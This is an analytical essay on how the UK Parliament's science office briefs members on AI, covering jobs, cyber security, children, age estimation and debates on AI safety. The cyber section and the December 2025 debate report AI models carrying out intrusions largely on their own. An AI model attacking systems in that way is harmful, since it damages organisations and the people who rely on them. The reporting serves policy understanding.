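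This may be one reason why job losses look limited so far. UKTN reports that fewer than one in 15 businesses had reduced their headcount because of AI, and that firms were three times more likely to retrain staff to work with it. ISER also found little effect on headcount. But Eastern Eye's *One in 25 UK workers say AI cost them job* reports that 4 per cent of workers surveyed by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, said they had lost a job to AI.

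These results conflict less than they appear to. The ONS survey counts businesses, so a company that cuts 5,000 posts counts the same as one that cuts two. A firm that stops recruiting graduates might not report a cut. Workers, meanwhile, do not always know why they lost a job and may blame AI for a decision that had other causes.

AI's effect on early-career workers, one of the main subjects of the POSTnote, is especially hard to check. ONS (2026) said in reply to a freedom of information request that it did not track how AI adoption relates to graduate employment. It has data on job advertisements that ask for little or no experience, but these only indicate demand for junior staff and cannot show that AI caused a change.

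The IPPR wants a law requiring employers to consult staff before introducing AI that could significantly affect jobs or conditions. Such a law would matter even if job losses stayed low, because the workers who kept their jobs would have to work with whatever system their employer chose.

### Cyber security

POST defines cyber resilience as an organisation's ability to keep its services running and its data safe when something goes wrong, which is broader than keeping attackers out. The National Cyber Security Centre identified 429 incidents in its 2025 annual review and classed 204 of them as nationally significant. After an attack on one NHS supplier in June 2024, the health service had to postpone 10,152 appointments and 1,710 elective procedures.

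POST's June 2026 rapid response says AI may help defenders by spotting unusual network activity, recognising AI-written phishing emails, finding software flaws and summarising incidents for security staff. It says most about "edge AI", which runs on a local device such as a laptop rather than in a distant data centre. An energy site using edge AI could keep responding to problems while its outside network was down, and would not have to send sensitive data elsewhere. However, local hardware usually cannot handle work as large or complex as a data centre can.

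POST gives no figures for how well any of these defences perform, so this part of the response is mainly a list of possibilities. Two of the nine outside experts POST thanks are from the National Edge AI Hub, which may help explain why edge AI has its own section.

The evidence on attacks is stronger. In April 2026, the government's AI Security Institute tested a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and judged that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own. Two government departments then wrote an open letter to business leaders. Many public bodies would also be easy targets, because 28 per cent of the public sector's IT in 2024 was "risky legacy" technology, which is old and hard to update. Replacing it takes money and skills that many organisations lack, and experts warn that AI cannot do this alone.

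American companies have about two thirds of the European cloud market, which has prompted concern about the UK's dependence on them. The government has provided £500 million to invest in UK AI projects. POST also reports a critical shortage of people who understand AI concepts and algorithms.

POST quotes the World Economic Forum's description of AI as a "double-edged sword" but does not say whether attackers or defenders will probably benefit first. Others were more definite within weeks. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), published on 22 June, the heads of the cyber agencies of the UK and four allies said that AI would improve defence over time but was also making attacks faster and more sophisticated. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence within months. *AI will elevate near-term cybersecurity risks* (Galvin, 2026) reports a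 similar view from the US National Academies, which expect greater risk at first and stronger security later if governments and companies invest and coordinate. If that order is right, the public sector should not wait for better defensive AI before replacing its old systems.

The response describes the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was at report stage in the Commons in May, and a voluntary code of practice with 13 principles for securing AI systems. It does not list policy considerations. A longer review might have caught a few slips. POST dates the government's "pro-innovation" approach to AI to February 2024, although Felix and Webb had already described it in January, and the response uses both the old and new names of the AI Security Institute.

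### Children

On 20 August 2026, POST published one POSTnote on children and social media and another on screens and AI. *The impacts of screen and AI use on children and young people*, the second of these, covers the benefits, risks and developmental effects of both under a single question. Grouping them makes sense from a parent's point of view, since a child may use a chatbot and watch videos on the same phone, but it is an awkward way to organise evidence because researchers had studied screens for many years before generative AI became widely available.

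POST's *Screen use and health in young people* (2020) summarises older research. Its main finding was that the effects of screen use depend on what children do on their devices, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Screen use can both support and inhibit child development*. Children aged 5 to 15 spent an average of 15 hours a week online in 2018, up from 9 in 2009.

The activity probably matters with AI too, but studies of television or gaming cannot show what happens when a program holds a conversation with a child or writes the child's homework. A week after POSTnote 778 came out, Leaton Gray reported that there was very little research on whether AI affects children's neurological development, and only fragmented research on creativity, critical thinking and spoken language. It therefore matters whether the study behind each claim in POSTnote 778 looked at AI or at screens in general.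 A study that used data from before November 2022 cannot have covered ChatGPT.

A review commissioned by the UK Government distinguishes harm to individual children from the average effect on all children, and notes that public debate often confuses the two. An average effect close to zero could still hide serious harm to a small number of children, and the same would be true of chatbots. In *Beyond the headlines* (2026), the government acknowledges significant gaps in the evidence on children's online lives but does not accept them as a reason to do nothing. Its consultation, launched in March 2026, covered AI chatbots as well as social media and gaming.

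Facial age estimation, an AI tool that websites use to keep children away from harmful material, has been measured much more. POST approached Subhajit Basu, a law professor, in May 2026, according to the University of Leeds' *School of Law academic advises Parliament on facial age estimation (FAE) technology*, and published his article on 16 July, far quicker than a POSTnote. Basu explains that the software turns a photograph into a set of numbers, which a model trained on faces of known ages uses to estimate the person's age.

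The usual measure of accuracy is the average gap between estimated and real age, which has fallen from 4.3 years to 3.1 on visa photographs. The best systems are still wrong by about 2.5 years on average for people aged 16 to 18, where the result often matters most, and the errors are consistently larger for female faces. Basu cites one supplier, Yoti, as reporting an average error of 1.3 years for ages 13 to 17, then cites a government study, according to which even an error of one or two years could make a 16-year-old look 18.

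Websites deal with this by setting a "challenge age" above the legal limit. A site for over-18s might ask anyone who looks younger than 25 for further proof of age. A 22-year-old then has to spend some time and give up some privacy, but the check keeps out most children.

The Home Office is considering the same technology for asylum seekers whose age is in doubt. It plans tests in 2026 and may use the results to advise officials from 2027. Existing methods are unreliable too. Of the people whom officials first judged to be adults in the second half of 2025, 17 per cent turned out to be children. A challenge age would be much less helpful here, because setting it high would place more adults in accommodation with children, setting it low would mean treating more children as adults, and many of these asylum seekers have no passport to prove their age. Basu asks whether Parliament should set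 stricter standards for high-risk uses such as immigration and require independent audits.

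## How MPs, peers and committees use the briefings

POST measures its influence mainly by counting citations. Bennett, who runs the office, reports that members, committees and the Commons Library cited its research in 54 different debates, reports and briefings from January to July 2025. Bennett also reports citations in 112 publications outside Parliament, and more than 190,000 views of POST's website in the first half of that year. The figures cover all POST's subjects, with no separate count for AI.

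The figure of 54 understates use. Each debate counts once, however many members cite POST in it. Members also often draw on a briefing without naming it, and nobody can track what they say in private meetings. But the total also includes Library briefings, and a citation in one of those shows only that a colleague in Parliament's research service found the work useful.

The other two figures are harder to interpret. The website had over 1,000 views a day, but Parliament has only 650 MPs and roughly 800 peers, so many readers were probably outsiders. Bennett's examples of outside citations include a government report on AI scenarios for 2030, a paper in a medical ethics journal and an *Express* article accusing Keir Starmer of "bending the knee" to China. Two of the three date from 2024, so the 112 citations may cover a longer period than the website views. The *Express* article also shows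 that impartial research can be used to support a partisan argument.

None of these counts can show whether a briefing changed anyone's mind. Bennett uses a 2023 review by Ouimet and colleagues of studies of legislatures, which found three main types of research use. Instrumental use helps someone make a decision, conceptual use helps them understand a subject, and symbolic use serves a political or strategic aim, such as supporting a position the member already holds. Symbolic use can be honest, since a member with a well-founded view still needs evidence to persuade others. Sorting speeches into these types involves some guesswork, because the types depend on a person's reasons and the public record contains only their words.

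### The debate on AI in schools, July 2025

Three members cited POST in a debate on generative AI in schools on 8 July 2025. It took place in Westminster Hall, a second Commons chamber where MPs do not vote on the subject of the debate, so no one had a decision to make that afternoon. These are the references in Hansard, the official record:

| Member | Reference to POST | Most likely use |
|---|---|---|
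| Helen Hayes (Labour), chair of the Education Committee | POST warns that misused AI can turn students into passive recipients of unreliable material | Supporting an argument |
| Helen Hayes, later in the speech | A POST briefing on "AI and wellbeing" notes that vulnerable pupils may benefit most from AI but are also most at risk | Understanding |
| Zöe Franklin (Liberal Democrat) | POST research indicates that relying too much on AI could erode skills | Supporting an argument |
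| Neil O'Brien (Conservative) | The debate builds on important work by POST, Ofsted and education officials | Courtesy only |

Franklin was the only one to quote POST directly. She quoted it accurately but left out the start of the sentence, where Felix and Webb attributed the point to "stakeholders" worried that depending too heavily on AI might cause "the erosion of teaching, writing and reasoning skills". Franklin told MPs that POST's research "indicates" this, which presented the stakeholders' worry as POST's own finding. She then immediately cited an MIT experiment in which, by her account, students who wrote with ChatGPT had much lower brain activity, so a listener would have taken both points as research results. POST's habit of attributing opinions to unnamed "stakeholders" makes this mistake easy, because a speechwriter in a hurry can cut such a vague word.

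Hayes's references are harder to trace. In the closest passages, Felix and Webb write more mildly that some education experts feared for pupils' critical thinking and that language models can produce biased or false text. Hayes did not give a full title for the briefing on wellbeing, and may have meant one of POST's two 2025 notes on AI in mental healthcare. The second reference comes closest to conceptual use because it describes a benefit and a risk for the same children, although Hayes made it in a speech calling for clearer guidance and tighter regulation.

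A fourth MP, Afzal Khan (Labour), may have used POST's work without saying so. He warned that language models are "liable to produce inappropriate, biased or factually incorrect outputs" and asked whether schools needed statutory rules. Felix and Webb's POSTnote contains an almost identical sentence. Khan could have taken the wording from the POSTnote or from someone else who had read it, and Bennett's method would miss either case.

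Members did not use some of the relevant POST material. Damian Hinds, the Conservative who opened the debate, did not cite POST. He argued that handwritten exams were the safest protection against cheating, with exceptions for some subjects and for pupils with special needs or disabilities. Felix and Webb had reported the Quality Assurance Agency's view that returning to such exams would be a backward step, but nobody mentioned it. The minister, Stephen Morgan, did not refer to POST either, and promised only to consider Hinds's point about exams.

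A briefing could still have influenced what happened later. A year later, the House of Commons Education Committee, chaired by Hayes, took evidence on the subject in *The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education* (2026). One witness came from IFOW, which had contributed to POST's briefing on employment. Committees can hear from the same experts as POST, so an idea that appears in both a briefing and a committee's evidence did not necessarily reach the committee through the briefing.

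### Committee reports

Select committees are closer to decisions than Westminster Hall debates because they make recommendations that the government has to respond to. According to Bennett, committees mainly take facts and figures from POST to support their conclusions. They also use briefings to choose inquiries, define terms, explain difficult concepts and refer readers to more information, and they sometimes quote POST in a recommendation.

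The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee uses an April 2024 POSTnote on disinformation in its report *The future of news* (2024). The note is one of two sources for the committee's definitions of disinformation, misinformation and "co-ordinated inauthentic behaviour", which means using networks of fake and real accounts to spread misleading content. The committee also recommends the note as further reading and cites it as evidence that people visit trustworthy websites far more than untrustworthy ones, though the committee adds that the method behind this finding is disputed.

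The committee's use of the definitions was conceptual. The point about websites contributed more to its argument, because it helped to show that the audience for false content does not necessarily grow as fast as the volume. The committee recommended a proportionate response to disinformation and warned against relying too much on technical fixes such as watermarks. POST was only a small part of the evidence for this, since the committee had heard 51 expert witnesses and reviewed over 600 pages of written submissions. The committee gives the POSTnote's number as 179 instead of 719 in two footnotes, so anyone searching for citations by number would miss them.

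The committee expected "autonomous agents" to mature within a few years and thought they might eventually run disinformation campaigns by themselves. POST's general briefings had said little about agents, so the committee cited a consultancy, a Reuters report about Microsoft and the website of an AI agent project. Some of these sources had commercial interests.

Bennett also lists the same committee's *AI and creative technology scaleups* (2025) among the reports that cited POST. The inquiry was about business growth, and in *UK risks becoming an ‘incubator economy’ if we don’t take action* (2025) the committee warned that promising British technology companies were moving abroad or selling to foreign owners. Bennett does not say what the committee took from POST, which could have been a definition or part of the case for a recommendation, so it is unclear how much the citation mattered.

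The Joint Committee on Human Rights does not mention POST in the summary or introduction of its September 2026 report on AI regulation. It credits its definition of AI to the Commons Library. POST's explainer on AI was nearly three years old by then, so a recent Library definition was a sensible choice. The committee also had help from more than 70 written submissions, ten evidence sessions and its specialist adviser, the law professor Karen Yeung.

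### Fellows and Thematic Research Leads

Most POST fellows write POSTnotes, but POST also places several with the Library or a committee, where they help to write briefings and support inquiries. Bennett gives the example of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's inquiry into the governance of AI. This work rarely leads to a citation. A fellow on a committee's team could influence which questions members ask a witness, and that may matter more than a footnote in the final report, but the published record would not show it.

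Thematic Research Leads are more senior. They are academics who spend three days a week in Parliament and keep their university posts. POST runs the scheme with UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. One of the eight leads covers AI. The leads help parliamentary staff with complicated questions from members, draft briefings on legislation, train staff and encourage other researchers to work with Parliament.

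This arrangement suits AI particularly well. If a company releases a model on Monday and a committee questions its executives on Wednesday, a specialist already in the building can help the committee's staff in time, while a POSTnote would take months. But the advice does not get the external review that a POSTnote does, and one part-time academic cannot be an expert on everything from chip supply to child safety. Outsiders also cannot judge how good the advice is, because much of it goes to staff in private.

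POST also helps members and committees find other experts. It did so more than 200 times in the first six months of 2025, including by arranging rapid consultations, writing research jointly with academics and publicising committees' calls for evidence. Committee staff can ask POST in confidence to suggest witnesses or help plan an inquiry.

### The debate on AI safety, December 2025

MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall on 10 December 2025. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, thanked two people for helping him prepare. Both were from PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. He also urged all MPs to read the briefing PauseAI had sent them. None of the 16 members who gave speeches cited POST, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), though Mohamed cited the Commons Library for a finding that data centres used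 2.5 per cent of the UK's electricity.

Gaps in POST's coverage explain part of this. Mohamed's main subject was the risk of people losing control of AI, and POST's general briefings had covered extreme risks only briefly. Mohamed also said that up to 8 million UK jobs were at risk, 13 days before POST published its note on AI and employment.

Several members were also worried about people using chatbots for mental health advice. POST had published its two notes on AI in mental healthcare that year, but nobody cited them. Most backbenchers had only three minutes to speak, which left little room to discuss research. A figure from a charity that had recently contacted them would have been easier to use than a briefing they had to find and read.

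A neutral account of what AI could do at the time would have helped the debate. Mohamed described a cyber attack in which Anthropic's Claude had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the intrusion by itself. Less than an hour later the Liberal Democrat Martin Wrigley, who had studied neural networks at university, said that "today's technology takes a question and gives us an answer". The disagreement was important because an AI that only answers questions needs different rules from one that can break into a network, but nobody addressed it directly.

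### What campaign groups offer

Another MP, Sarah Russell, noticed people in the public gallery from ControlAI, a group that wants an international ban on superintelligence. ControlAI began meeting parliamentarians in September 2024 and asks them to sign a statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. By its own count, more than 100 had signed by February 2026, although MPs and their staff had warned at the start that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

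ControlAI asks for a meeting, explains the problem in person, answers objections and then makes a specific request, whereas POST gives MPs several thousand words and no recommendation. ControlAI learned to make its request early in the conversation after one parliamentarian interrupted to ask what they could do about the problem. MPs typically have two to five staff and deal with everything from bus routes to defence, so they value a short explanation and a clear next step.

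Campaigners can also raise subjects that an official research service has neglected. ControlAI does not have to compete for a place in a research programme and can return to the same MP whenever there is news. Members were discussing superintelligence in Parliament well before POST approved its project on the future of AI. ControlAI and PauseAI are probably part of the reason, as are the warnings of prominent scientists Mohamed quoted, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

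The case for POST is that campaigners choose evidence to win support. A member who meets only ControlAI may never hear from a researcher who thinks superintelligence is unlikely or a ban unworkable. A technology company's lobbyist would be equally selective for the other side. POST interviews people on several sides and lets them comment on the draft, so an MP can cite its briefings to an opponent who would dismiss one from PauseAI. They are also more useful to someone who is undecided.

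ControlAI's 100 signatures and POST's 54 citations are both counts of public acts, but a signature also shows a member's position. It does not show how well the member understands the arguments, or whether they would still support a ban if it had serious drawbacks. Members can use help from both organisations, and would benefit from reading a neutral briefing before they sign anything.

### The inquiry opened in October 2026

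A Commons inquiry that held its first session on 13 October 2026 is the next large test of what Parliament knows about AI safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced the long-term investigation of AI adoption, safety and governance in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Its chair, Liam Byrne, said the committee would map the new risks and propose rules to deal with them. He said officials had just admitted to the committee that the government had still not decided how or when to act.

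The announcement does not mention POST, and the witness list in *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) includes nobody from POST. The first panel had four witnesses, including Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Geoffrey Irving of Resolution. The committee described the panel as former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, followed by the director of the AI Security Institute and two senior civil servants.

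POST's absence from the witness list is unsurprising, because committees call witnesses to defend a decision or give an opinion, and POST avoids taking positions. Its staff may have suggested witnesses or questions in private, but there is no public evidence that they did.

The committee also started its inquiry before POST had a suitable briefing ready. POST had approved "Future of artificial intelligence (AI)" only 11 weeks earlier. But the inquiry has no fixed end, and the committee plans separate calls for evidence on particular questions as they arise. It also intends to test government and industry accounts against independent evidence. Once finished, POST's briefing could still help the committee choose those questions and challenge the companies' answers.
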